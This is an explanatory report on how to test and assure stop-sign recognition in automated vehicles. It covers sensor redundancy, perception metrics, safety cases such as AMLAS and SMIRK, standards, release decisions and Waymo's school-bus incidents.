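A tester can avoid assuming independence by testing the camera on signs that the map lacks. If those make up 1% of encounters, the camera may miss at most 1% of them for the joint rate to meet the target. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 299 encounters with unmapped signs and no misses, a hundredth of the number needed to test the overall rate. The camera in the example would miss about six of the 299 signs, so it would fail. This method works only if the 1% share is right and the map reliably makes the car stop at all the other signs. A season of heavy road works could double the share of unmapped signs, which would double the joint miss rate.

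A backup can also add false alarms. If the car stops whenever the camera detects a sign or the map shows one, it will stop at a junction where the city has removed a sign that is still on the map.

### Mobileye's argument for testing sensors separately

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out Mobileye's plan for using redundancy to shorten tests. The target was at most one accident caused by a sensing mistake in 10⁹ hours of driving. Recording that much driving in one year would take 3.3 million cars. The paper proposes three sensing subsystems, built separately on different technologies, that vote on whether a situation is dangerous.

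The vote goes wrong only if at least two subsystems make the same kind of mistake. If each misses a danger with probability p, and any two miss it together at most c times as often as independence would predict, then each pair fails with probability at most c × p². There are three pairs, so the limit for misses is 3 × c × p². False alarms have the same limit, which gives:

**chance of either mistake ≤ 6 × c × p²**

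If c is 1 and p is 10⁻⁵, the limit is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. Engineers would then need on the order of 10⁵ examples, instead of 10⁹, to test each subsystem separately.

For the camera and map above, c is 20, because they fail together 20 times more often than they would if their failures were independent. With that value, Mobileye's limit rises to 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, twelve times the target. In the worst case, the subsystems would always fail together and c would be 100,000, which testing them separately could not reveal.

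Measuring c directly at this level is hardly possible. Collecting 100 failures of one subsystem would take about 10 million examples. Even if another subsystem handled all 100 correctly, the pair's joint failure rate could still be 3 × 10⁻⁷, about 300 times the target. The argument therefore depends on engineering reasons to believe that the failures are unrelated. With a target of 1 in 10,000 and a map that lacks 1% of signs, the tester can measure the overlap instead.

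Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do give reasons. Radar works in bad weather but can be confused by metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but the camera tends to miss objects while the lidar may report objects that aren't there, and the calculation counts those two kinds of mistake separately. These reasons are more convincing for large obstacles than for stop signs. Radar cannot read a sign, and a map won't include a sign held by a road worker. In a majority vote between camera, lidar and map, the map would always count against that sign, so the car would stop only if the camera and the lidar both recognised it.

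Evidence from neural networks also counts against assuming that errors are independent. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) concludes from preliminary experiments that networks' errors may be related even when the networks use different sources of data. It cautions that the findings do not apply directly to sensors as different as cameras, lidar and radar. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes faults that can defeat even a combination of such sensors. A software fault may freeze or delay data before the system combines them. A calibration fault can shift the sensors' measurements relative to one another while each sensor still appears to work normally.

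*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* recommends separate channels that can each operate the car, for example one using cameras and another using only radar and lidar. Mud on a camera lens would then affect only the camera channel, whereas it could corrupt a single model of the scene built from all the sensors. For stop signs, the radar and lidar channel would detect little more than a reflective plate of the right shape.

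### Scoring a detector by its effect on the plan

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed scoring a detector by how much its mistakes change the car's plan. They trained a neural planner on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths. For each scene, they gave the planner the true objects and then the objects the detector had reported. Each time, it returned probabilities for the car's position over the next few seconds. The score, called PKL, adds up the difference between the two forecasts at each moment:

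**difference = sum over positions of P × ln(P ÷ Q)**

P is the probability of a position when the planner receives the true objects, and Q is the probability of that position when it receives the detected ones, so a perfect detector scores zero.

Applied to a stop sign, with two possible outcomes and invented probabilities, the calculation could look like this:

| Situation | Chance of stopping, sign reported | Chance of stopping, sign missed | Difference |
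|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 99% | 5% | 2.9 |
| Behind a stopped car | 99% | 98% | 0.003 |

The miss on the empty road counts about 900 times as much as the miss with a car in front. That is a fair measure of the immediate consequences, but the detector may have failed in exactly the same way both times. A tester who wants to know how often it misses signs should count both misses equally.

Philion and colleagues found that missed vehicles raised the PKL score more when they were near or fast. When PKL and standard metrics disagreed about which mistakes were worse, people shown the scenes agreed with PKL 79% of the time. The researchers tested PKL on vehicles and other objects but not signs, and assumed that other road users do not react to the car during the forecast. The planner's most likely position was on average 1.27 metres from the true one, which is accurate enough to rank mistakes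 but not to show whether a car stops at a line.

The scores also depend on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that results are comparable only within the same planner, so a company that replaces its planner has to rescore the old and new detectors. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) avoids this dependence by scoring the detected boxes with simple geometric rules. It compares these scores with collision rates in closed-loop simulation, where the car's actions change what it encounters next.

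### From a table of errors to the chance of stopping

Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, calculated how likely a car is to obey a driving rule. They started from a confusion matrix, a table of how often a classifier gives each answer for each kind of object. In their example, the car must stop just before a pedestrian on the pavement, but must not stop there if nobody is there. When a pedestrian is present, the classifier answers "pedestrian" 10 times in 15, "other object" twice and "empty" three times.

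The method has three steps:

1. For every position and speed of the car, work out what the controller does after each possible answer.
2. Give each resulting move the probability of that answer from the confusion matrix.
3. Use a program called a model checker to add up the probabilities of all sequences of moves that obey the rule.

From the highest starting speed, the car has to slow down at every step. "Pedestrian" and "other object" both make it slow down, but at the last step only "pedestrian" makes it stop. The chance of stopping is therefore:

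**(12 ÷ 15)⁹ × (10 ÷ 15) ≈ 0.09**

The paper prints 0.895, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. The classifier would recognise the pedestrian at least once in ten looks with a probability of 99.998%, but the car still fails to stop 91% of the time because its controller acts only on the latest classification and discards the previous one. With the same classifier, a controller that kept a record of detected pedestrians would do far better.

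Badithela and colleagues also found that no single setting of the classifier was best for both rules. Raising recall made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop when no one was there. Their calculation covers only scenes in which nothing but the car moves. It also treats each error as independent of earlier ones, so it would miss the danger of a sign that stays undetectable for a whole approach.

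A confusion matrix from a limited test is also uncertain. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to account for this uncertainty. They divided the distance to an obstacle into bands and calculated a confidence interval for the detection rate in each. They widened the intervals because the detection rate can vary within a band. A model checker combined these ranges with a model of the car and its brakes to calculate lower and upper limits on the chance of a collision.

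They tested the method on emergency braking in the CARLA simulator, with the detector YOLO11 and a stationary Toyota Prius. They collected 181,000 detection results from 500 approaches at a constant 6 metres per second. Then they let the braking system control the car in another 500 approaches, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of them, which puts the true collision rate between 62% and 70%. The new method's range included the true rate at every band width, while the older method, which used the measured detection rates without confidence intervals, never produced a range that did. The new method's ranges could be wide, however.

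The crash rate describes a deliberately demanding set-up, not production cars. The method also treats the 181,000 results as independent, which is a problem for stop signs. The results came from only 500 approaches, about 362 per approach, and many of the images must have been almost identical, so assuming independence makes the confidence intervals too narrow. The extra widening seems to have made up for that in this experiment, but it may not elsewhere.

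Pooling data from different conditions causes another error. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) built separate error models for bright and dark scenes in TaxiNet, a vision system for steering aircraft on the ground. Every sequence that included darkness had an extremely high chance of error, which a single model of the pooled data would have hidden. Someone testing stop-sign recognition should therefore fit an error model for each group of conditions before calculating what the car will do.

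### Adding realistic errors to a simulator

Simulating a whole street in enough detail to test a camera takes a lot of computing power. A perception error model avoids this by imitating only the mistakes. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) proposes putting such a model in place of the car's sensors and recognition software. For stop signs, the procedure would be:

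1. Run the recogniser on recorded drives and compare its output with the ground truth.
2. Fit a model of its errors, including how often it misses a sign, for how long, and how wrongly it places the sign.
3. In the simulator, take the true position of each sign and let the model remove, delay or move it.
4. Give the result to the real planner and count how often the car runs a sign or brakes for no reason.

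Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, fitted error models using the public dataset nuScenes and the open-source driving software Apollo, and ran them in the simulator SVL. They compared cameras, lidar and the two combined, and concluded that the virtual tests exposed limitations in the usual accuracy metrics.

The fitted model has to reproduce the runs of missed frames. If engineers copy only the 90% recall from the first example into the simulator and draw each frame's result independently at random, the simulated car will recognise every sign, even if the real system misses one sign in ten. A safer option is to replay whole recorded sequences of the recogniser's output, indexed by distance from the sign. This preserves the runs exactly as they happened, but it can't produce runs that were never recorded.

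### Promising the planner a limit on errors

A perception contract states which outputs the planner has to be able to handle. The computer scientist Sayan Mitra and his colleagues developed the idea because nobody can write a complete specification of what a neural network should do with every possible image. As *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines it, a contract M gives a set of permitted outputs for each true state of the car. The recogniser h keeps the contract if:

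**h(x, e) is in M(x), for every safe state x and every environment e that the contract covers**

The other half of the contract concerns the controller, which must keep the car in a safe state whichever permitted output it receives.

A contract for a stop sign at 30 mph might permit either answer while the car is more than 45 metres from the line, and only "stop sign" from there onwards. If the planner then brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the car needs about 43 metres to stop, so engineers can prove that it stops in time. The proof covers every pattern of flickering between the two answers beyond 45 metres, including patterns that no test produced. Engineers still have to show that the recogniser meets the contract in at least 9,999 of 10,000 encounters, which takes the same tests as before, but counting only the errors that break the contract.

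Researchers have built perception contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing, and used them to prove, for example, that a car stays in its lane. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) includes case studies of landing by camera. Such a proof holds only in the environments the contract covers, so fog that was absent from the data could invalidate it.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* also uses a contract in reverse. Software works out which true states could have produced a given output, then uses a measure of risk to decide how to respond. In the stop-sign example, the contract permits the answer "no sign" at 50 metres even when a sign is there. A cautious car could therefore slow down for the junction until it was close enough for the answer to be reliable.

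### Why both recorded and closed-loop tests are necessary

A recording shows only what the cameras recorded on the path the car took. Suppose a driver approached a stop sign at 30 mph. Between 60 metres from the line and the full-braking deadline at 26 metres, the camera recorded about 38 frames. If the software under test had slowed the car to 15 mph at 60 metres because of uncertainty about the junction, the deadline would have moved to about 10 metres and the software would have received about 112 frames. The recording cannot show whether the software would have recognised the sign in the extra time.

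The car's actions can also cause recognition failures. Hard braking tips the nose down and moves the sign in the image. If the tracker then loses the sign, the planner may release the brakes, then brake again with less room when the tracker finds it. In a recording, the same lost frames would look harmless because a human driver was controlling the car. A closed-loop test, in a simulator or on a track, shows the whole sequence.

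Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that engineers can use recordings to test sensing but not planning, because other road users respond to what the car does. They accept that the car's driving affects what its sensors see, but consider the effect small enough to correct by adding altered data. That is plausible if the system approaches signs much as the recorded drivers did, but less so if a new planner brakes later or stops where a parked van hides the sign.

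They also warn against relying on simulation alone. A simulator may correctly predict the accident rate of one version of the planner and still fail with the next. For example, the new version might occasionally make a strange manoeuvre that confuses human drivers, and the simulator might not model their confusion. The simulator therefore needs checking again when the planner changes.

Recorded encounters are still necessary because they contain real fog and hedges, as often as these occur on the road. Recordings also let engineers run two versions of the recogniser on the same approach, which Philion and colleagues note is difficult on the road, where no scene repeats exactly. It is sensible to measure recognition errors on tens of thousands of recordings and use closed-loop tests to find out what the car does after each kind of error. If the simulated car departs far from the recorded approach,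 the recorded output no longer applies, and engineers should repeat that case on a track.

### Testing a system that never reports a sign

Even if an end-to-end network doesn't output sign detections, a tester can count how often the car stops before the line and measure how far away it starts to slow down. But it is hard to tell whether the car stopped for the sign or for the junction, the painted line or the vehicle in front.

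On a test track, the tester can separate these causes by repeating each approach with the sign covered. The counts below are invented.

| | Stops with the sign covered | Drives on with the sign covered |
|---|---|---|
| **Stops with the sign visible** | 400 | 595 |
| **Drives on with the sign visible** | 0 | 5 |

The car stopped at 99.5% of the visible signs. But in 400 of the 1,000 approaches it would have stopped anyway, so those stops don't show whether it recognised the sign. It failed to stop in five of the 600 approaches in which it needed the sign, a rate of 83 in 10,000 rather than the 50 in 10,000 for all approaches. The tester should repeat some pairs without changing anything, to measure how much the car's behaviour varies by itself.

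A stop sign held by a road worker on a straight, empty road is an even clearer test, because there is no junction or line to prompt a stop. The worker can show the stop face on some approaches and the other face on the rest, in random order. If the car stops only for the stop face, it has recognised the sign or a cue that always accompanies it, such as the worker's posture. Varying the worker and the pose would help to rule out such cues.

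Testing only whether the car stops in ordinary driving takes more driving than testing recognition directly. If other cues make the car stop in nine out of ten cases where it misses the sign, then a car that misses 1 sign in 10,000 runs only 1 in 100,000. Showing a rate that low takes 299,572 encounters without a failure, ten times as many as the direct test. The tester would also learn little about how the car behaves in places without those cues.

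Engineers with access to the network could train a small classifier on one of its middle layers, as in Tesla's patented method for selecting images, and measure how early the classifier detects a stop sign. If the classifier detects the sign, the information is present at that layer, but later layers may not use it to brake. If the classifier misses the sign, the network may still hold the information in a form the classifier cannot read. The engineers should therefore compare the classifier's results with those of the covered-sign tests before using the classifier to count misses.

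## Putting the evidence into a safety case and deciding on release

After this testing, a company has a definition, thousands of labelled encounters, track results and a simulator report. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It shows a reviewer which result supports which claim, and which claims lose their support if a result is wrong.

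### A safety case for stop signs

In the invented example below, the top claim is that the system misses a stop sign or fails to brake for it in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters on public roads in the named city and in the listed conditions. Four sub-claims support this claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 keeps injuries below the agreed limit | List of signs under state law, stopping distances, accident records, the chain from a missed sign to an injury | The map or other software catches nine failures in ten |
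| Data: the test encounters are a fair sample of those in use | Random choice of routes and hours, measured exposures, a check of the labels against the road authority's list of signs | The city's signs, road works and weather stay as they were |
| Test result: the system misses at most 0.5 signs in 10,000 | No misses at 60,000 different signs, with recordings that the engineers had never used | The labellers did not overlook the same signs as the system |
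| Behaviour: after recognising a sign in time, the car fails to stop in at most 0.5 cases in 10,000 | 60,000 simulated approaches without a failure, and matching runs on a track | The simulated planner and brakes behave like the real ones |

The last two limits add up to the top claim's limit of 1 in 10,000. If the company had used the whole allowance for recognition, none would have been left for braking. Each limit has 95% confidence, so their sum has at least 90% confidence. A company that wants 95% confidence in the top claim needs longer tests. False alarms need a second set of claims.

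A reviewer can now challenge each assumption separately. For example, if the map and the other software catch only five failures in ten, injuries are five times the limit, even if every test result is correct. The data assumption is probably the weakest of the four because, unlike the others, it can become false after release. A representative sample can stop being representative when the city starts a season of road works.

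### How AMLAS builds the argument

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a general method for building such a case around a component that learns from data. Their method, developed at the University of York, has six stages:

1. **Scoping.** Engineers decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements the component must meet, allowing for backups and human supervision.
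2. **Requirements.** They turn these into measurable requirements for performance and for robustness to changing conditions.
3. **Data.** They specify data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and collect separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. **Learning.** They train the network and test it on the internal set.
5. **Verification.** People sufficiently independent of the developers check every requirement, using data that the developers have not seen.
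6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the network in the vehicle, test the whole, and record the errors they expect and how the vehicle will cope with them.

At the end of each stage, the engineers add their own claims and evidence to a template for part of the argument. If verification exposes a weakness, they go back to an earlier stage.

AMLAS does not determine how much risk is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues treat that as an input, which may come from the record of an existing system, from standards, or from experts and users. Shahbeigi and colleagues add that AMLAS, like other frameworks, does not specify how to identify the full range of conditions that degrade a camera's images. A company can therefore complete all six stages even if it has accepted too much risk and overlooked some of those conditions.

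A reviewer should also challenge the guidance's example of a pedestrian detector that must be 80% accurate, where the car makes up for errors in single frames by taking the majority result across a series of frames. Majority voting can correct scattered errors, but not if the detector misses the same fifth of pedestrians in every frame.

### From a limit on crashes to a limit on misses

The hardest step to justify is often the link between the detector's performance and the vehicle's safety. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) point to an earlier template for safety cases. One of its sample claims limits a vehicle to 89 crashes per million miles, and another states that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template does not show how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

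Their own template starts from a limit on the probability of a crash caused by a perception error, and assumes that every other part of the car works as designed. Engineers then break the limit down:

1. They list the driving situations in which a wrong move leads to a crash. For each one, they work out which sequences of perception errors would cause that move. Salay and colleagues call such a pair a hazardous misperception pattern.
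2. For each pattern, they set limits on how often the situation occurs, how often the errors occur in it, and how often the two together end in a crash. They also have to argue that the list of error sequences is complete.
3. They divide the limit on errors among conditions that affect only perception.
4. They divide it again into limits on errors in single frames, which a tester can measure.

In simplified form:

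**crash rate ≤ sum over patterns of (rate of the situation × rate of the errors in it × chance that they cause a crash)**

For a stop sign, the situation might be that the car approaches while another car is crossing, and the error sequence might be that the system reports no sign from 43 metres away up to the line. Salay and colleagues' method has the same structure as the earlier calculation from injuries to a miss rate, but adds the sequence of errors and the division by condition. The next table divides the allowance of 0.5 misses in 10,000 in this way, using invented values.

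| Conditions | Share of encounters | Misses allowed per 10,000 encounters in these conditions | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 97% | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| Fog or heavy rain | 2% | 5 | 0.10 |
| Sign at least half hidden | 1% | 20 | 0.20 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **0.49** |

Dividing the overall rate between conditions gives the engineers a realistic target for hidden signs, which they can support with about 1,500 encounters without a miss. But it makes the target for clear views so strict that they need about 150,000 such encounters to support it. A company that only needs the overall rate should test that directly. Dividing the rate is worth the extra testing where a miss is more dangerous in one condition than in another, for instance because fog also disables the backup.

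The safety case deduces the limit on crashes from the limits obtained by measurement and a set of assumptions, so the crash limit holds if those limits hold and the assumptions are true. A reviewer should therefore concentrate on the assumptions. For example, the list of error sequences may omit the case where the system recognises a sign in time but loses it halfway through braking. The assumption that everything else works as designed also excludes a dirty camera, unless the engineers add its failure rate separately.

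### SMIRK, a published safety case

Carmakers rarely publish a complete safety case. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published one in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* for the learned component of a pedestrian emergency-braking system that exists only in a simulator. They followed AMLAS, produced all 34 documents it calls for, and released the software and data.

SMIRK's radar detects objects less than four seconds from a collision. A camera network then determines whether the object is a pedestrian. Before the car brakes, a "safety cage" uses a second network to compress and rebuild the image. A poor reconstruction suggests that the object is unlike anything in the training data. The operational design domain is deliberately limited to simple country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic.

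Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on 208,884 new images. The results count frames rather than encounters.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With the safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
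| Sequences of five frames with two or more misses | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the system meets all its requirements. They published enough for readers to check this conclusion, but some of their argument fails when checked.

The last row shows one problem. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the results compare the system with a limit of 3%. The system's rate is 2.3%, so it fails the written requirement even though it is within the 3% limit.

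Without the safety cage, the network made too many false detections, mostly of simple shapes and of children whose boxes fitted badly. The cage removed 307 of these within 80 metres, but it also rejected 2,762 correct detections of pedestrians. The published counts show that 2,546 of these rejections, or 92%, were of one figure, a male construction worker. The training data contained two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so the cage presumably treated his work clothes as unfamiliar.

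All the rejections happened within 50 metres. The three figures in the test appeared in the same scenarios, so about a third of the close images show the worker. The system missed him in roughly 9% of those, above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues checked children separately, as the most troublesome group, and found that the system passed, but they did not check the worker separately. A stop-sign system has to cope with road workers because they hold signs.

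The design makes such a rejection more serious than one lost frame. Once the cage has rejected an object, it goes on rejecting it.

Borg and colleagues then tested the complete system in 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians, chosen to cover every pair of conditions. The car braked at the first opportunity in all of them, including four with the construction worker, but it hit the pedestrian twice. In both collisions, the pedestrian had started within 20 metres of the car. The car had slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second in one and had barely slowed from 16 in the other. It never braked for the simple shapes. Four successes with the worker are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%, so they do not settle the doubt about him.

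Another weakness is that the 93% figure is not based on an acceptable number of injuries. It comes from an example in AMLAS, and Borg and colleagues then confirmed that their system could achieve it.

The team also acknowledges that it did not systematically study how the case would carry over to a real car, and that every pedestrian had the same radar signature. It found it hard to specify what a simulator should contain besides pedestrians, because nothing appears in it unless somebody adds it. Recall fell to 78% for pedestrians partly outside the picture. The industrial partners were so wary of liability that the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what. A company releasing a real car could not do that, because a reviewer needs to know who is responsible for each claim.

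### Who is responsible for each assumption

The governance part of Carlton and Eshete's traffic-sign risk profile is mainly about responsibility. NIST hosts the profile on its website, but it is version 0.0, from December 2023, and its text describes it as a thesis, so it has no force as a standard. It applies NIST's general framework for managing AI risks to sign recognition in cars at Level 3 and above, and covers governance, product specifications, testing before release, risk management and incidents.

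Its central tool is a risk register, a list of every known risk with its likelihood, impact, responsible people and planned response. One specialist maintains the register throughout the product's life, and everyone involved must report new risks immediately. For the stop-sign case, each assumption in the first table could have its own entry. The entry for road works might name the person who compares the share of temporary signs with the share in the test sample every month, and state the level at which the company has to test again.

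Carlton and Eshete also want companies to publish how they developed and evaluated the system. In their survey, 56.6% of respondents said they would feel more comfortable if they could see test data, and 64.2% wanted to understand the risks. As SMIRK shows, outsiders can also use published material to find mistakes that the developers overlooked.

### What standards and regulators require

Four documents are especially relevant to perception. ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm from systems that work as designed but are not good enough, such as a fault-free camera that cannot pick out a sign in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, and ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design and testing of complete automated driving systems. UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products.

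| Document | What a developer has to do about perception |
|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Look for known and unknown situations that lead to harm, improve the system, and judge whether the remaining risk is small enough |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Set safety requirements for the AI component, and justify the data and tests behind it |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Show how perception contributes to the safety of the whole driving system |
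| UL 4600 | Argue in a safety case that perception and machine learning are adequate for the operational design domain |

None of the four standards sets an acceptable miss rate for stop signs. Borg and colleagues note that ISO 21448 and similar standards leave each organisation to decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. ISO 21448 also excludes deliberate attacks, so a developer has to deal with tampered signs separately. A certificate of compliance can show that a company followed a process, but the assessor still has to ask what miss rate the company achieved.

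The United Nations working party on automated vehicles agreed a draft regulation for automated driving systems in January 2026 and sent it to its parent body for a vote in June. Such regulations need about six months' notice, so even if adopted in June, it could not take effect before the end of 2026. The draft assesses the vehicle as a whole, through an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case, tests on tracks and roads, and monitoring after release. Perception has to be good enough for the car to obey traffic law and drive as well as a competent and careful human driver, but the draft sets no figure equivalent to the 90% in the EU's rule for speed-limit displays. The manufacturer would again propose the miss rate, and the authority could question it.

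### Deciding on release

Waymo described how it approves software in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025). The company judges a release against several criteria together, including the predicted risk of collisions, performance in staged conflicts and compliance with the rules of the road. Senior staff then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This is the company's own account, and outsiders cannot tell from it how close a particular release came to failing.

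Stop-sign results can inform a release decision both as direct evidence about whether the vehicle obeys the rules of the road and as an input to predicting collisions. Poor stop-sign results should also be enough to block a release on their own. Otherwise, good results on motorways could offset a detector's failure to recognise stop signs held by road workers.

Before the test, the company should write down what it will do with each possible result. An illustrative rule for stop signs has three outcomes:

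- **Release**, if the overall limit and the limit for every condition group are met.
- **Release with restrictions**, if only certain groups fail and the car can reliably avoid those conditions.
- **Hold**, if the overall limit fails, or if a failing group cannot be avoided. No operator can promise that its cars will never meet a road worker.

A restriction works only if the car can detect when it applies. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance argue that a fixed safety argument can quickly become outdated on the road, and propose recalculating confidence while the car drives. In their design for a self-parking car, a probability model combines evidence about the data and the network with current measurements of conditions such as fog and light. It estimates how likely the detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is. A robotaxi could slow down or stop driving when the estimate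 is low or uncertain. But the model can't replace missing tests. If nobody has measured the miss rate in fog, the model should report very high uncertainty in fog.

### Are crash statistics enough?

Some people would skip most of this work and judge the car by its crashes. Crash statistics measure the outcome that matters, injuries, whatever their cause, including errors that nobody listed and combinations of conditions that nobody tested. They also reflect the effect of backups, so nobody has to guess how often these work. The accuracy of the sign detector may be a poor guide to the car's safety, since a car with a mediocre detector may be safe if it slows down at every junction, and one with a perfect detector may still hit cyclists. Waymo's cars have already driven far enough to compare their injury rates with those of human drivers.

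The case against relying on these statistics is that they arrive after the release and can hide a rare failure among other failures. In the invented chain from earlier, a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 causes one injury per 100 million miles. Suppose a robotaxi fleet causes 20 injuries per 100 million miles in total, and an update makes the miss rate ten times worse.

| | Before the update | After the update |
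|---|---|---|
| Misses per 10,000 encounters | 1 | 10 |
| Injuries from missed signs per 100 million miles | 1 | 10 |
| All injuries per 100 million miles | 20 | 29 |
| Human drivers, for comparison | 77 | 77 |

The fleet still looks 62% safer than human drivers. A thousand cars that each drive 30 miles a day would need 11 months to cover 10 million miles, and in that time the update would add about one injury to the two expected anyway, too few to distinguish from chance. A test of the recogniser would produce about one miss in every 1,000 encounters, so it would expose the problem before the update reached customers.

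Crash statistics are therefore the better check on the whole car, but a poor basis for approving a new detector, city or kind of sign. They can also help correct the safety case, because if cars run stop signs and cause injuries more often than the chain predicts, one of its inputs is wrong. A low injury rate is weaker evidence that the inputs are right, since other road users may have prevented injuries by braking.

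### Questions for the assessor

An assessor with limited time can learn a lot from how a company answers the following questions.

| Question | Answer that should worry the assessor |
|---|---|
| Where does the limit on misses come from? | "It was in a published example", or "it is what the system achieved" |
| Who decided which signs to exclude? | The developers, after they had seen the results |
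| How many different signs did the cars pass? | Only the number of miles or frames |
| What is the worst result for any group, and how many encounters is it based on? | An average over all groups |
| How many real signs does each filter against false alarms reject? | "It only removes mistakes" |
| What happens if the backup fails in the same conditions as the camera? | "The two are independent", with no measurements |
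| Is the tested software the software you will release? | "Apart from a few small improvements" |
| Which result would have stopped the release? | "We would have looked at the whole picture" |
| Which assumption do you expect to fail first, and who will notice? | "We don't expect any of them to fail" |

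## Checking the claim after release: the school-bus incidents

Once a car is in service, it passes signs that testers didn't choose, and the company has to work out from logs and complaints whether its claimed miss rate still holds. Waymo's trouble with school buses shows that this is hard even for a company that owns every car it has to check. When an American school bus picks up or drops off children, it flashes red lights and swings out one or more stop arms. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* explains that drivers in Texas must stop and may not move off until the bus does.

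### From the first video to the recall query

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street in Atlanta next to a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove round the front of the bus near children who were getting off, and continued down the other side past the stop arm. A local television station showed the video. In October, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry. The agency noted in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and that similar incidents had probably happened before.

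Austin had plenty of evidence because its school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the bus drivers had not reported Waymo's cars, and people found the violations only when they reviewed the video. The district's lawyers counted 19 violations since August, or 1.5 a week, in a letter of 20 November (Austin ISD, 2025, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*). Five had happened after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that it had updated the software. The lawyers demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road during school travel hours.

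Those five violations are weaker evidence against the update than they seem, because the cars involved may still have had the old software. Waymo installed the update gradually between 5 and 17 November, and the last of the 19 violations was on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The gradual installation can't explain an incident on 1 December, when a Waymo car passed a bus that had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute, as the district told FOX Business in *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*.

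Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but refused to suspend its service during school hours (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The recall covered 3,067 cars, all of which already had the new software. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said the update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). By mid-January, Austin had counted 24 violations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can recommend changes but not require them, was also investigating.

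On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to examine whether the update was an adequate remedy. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post about the filing, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, but that the agency is keeping the total confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). NHTSA has not concluded that the remedy failed, though a query can lead it to demand another recall.

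### The wrong answer on 12 January

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives an unusually detailed preliminary account of one incident after the recall. On a clear, dry morning, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction on an undivided road in Austin. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for it, while three other cars drove past.

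The Waymo car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus. The worker answered "No", and the Waymo car drove on while the stop arms were still out. A car behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

The worker's answer was wrong, but may not have been the only failure. The question combined whether the vehicle was a school bus with whether its signals were active, so a "No" didn't show which part the worker had got wrong. The worker may also have had a poor picture. The car's software let that one answer outweigh whatever its cameras had detected. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

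An ordinary recognition test would probably have counted this encounter as a success, because the car stopped in time. The stricter rule suggested earlier, that the car must keep recognising the sign until it has stopped, would also have missed the error. For a school bus, the rule has to require recognition until the bus withdraws its stop arm or drives away.

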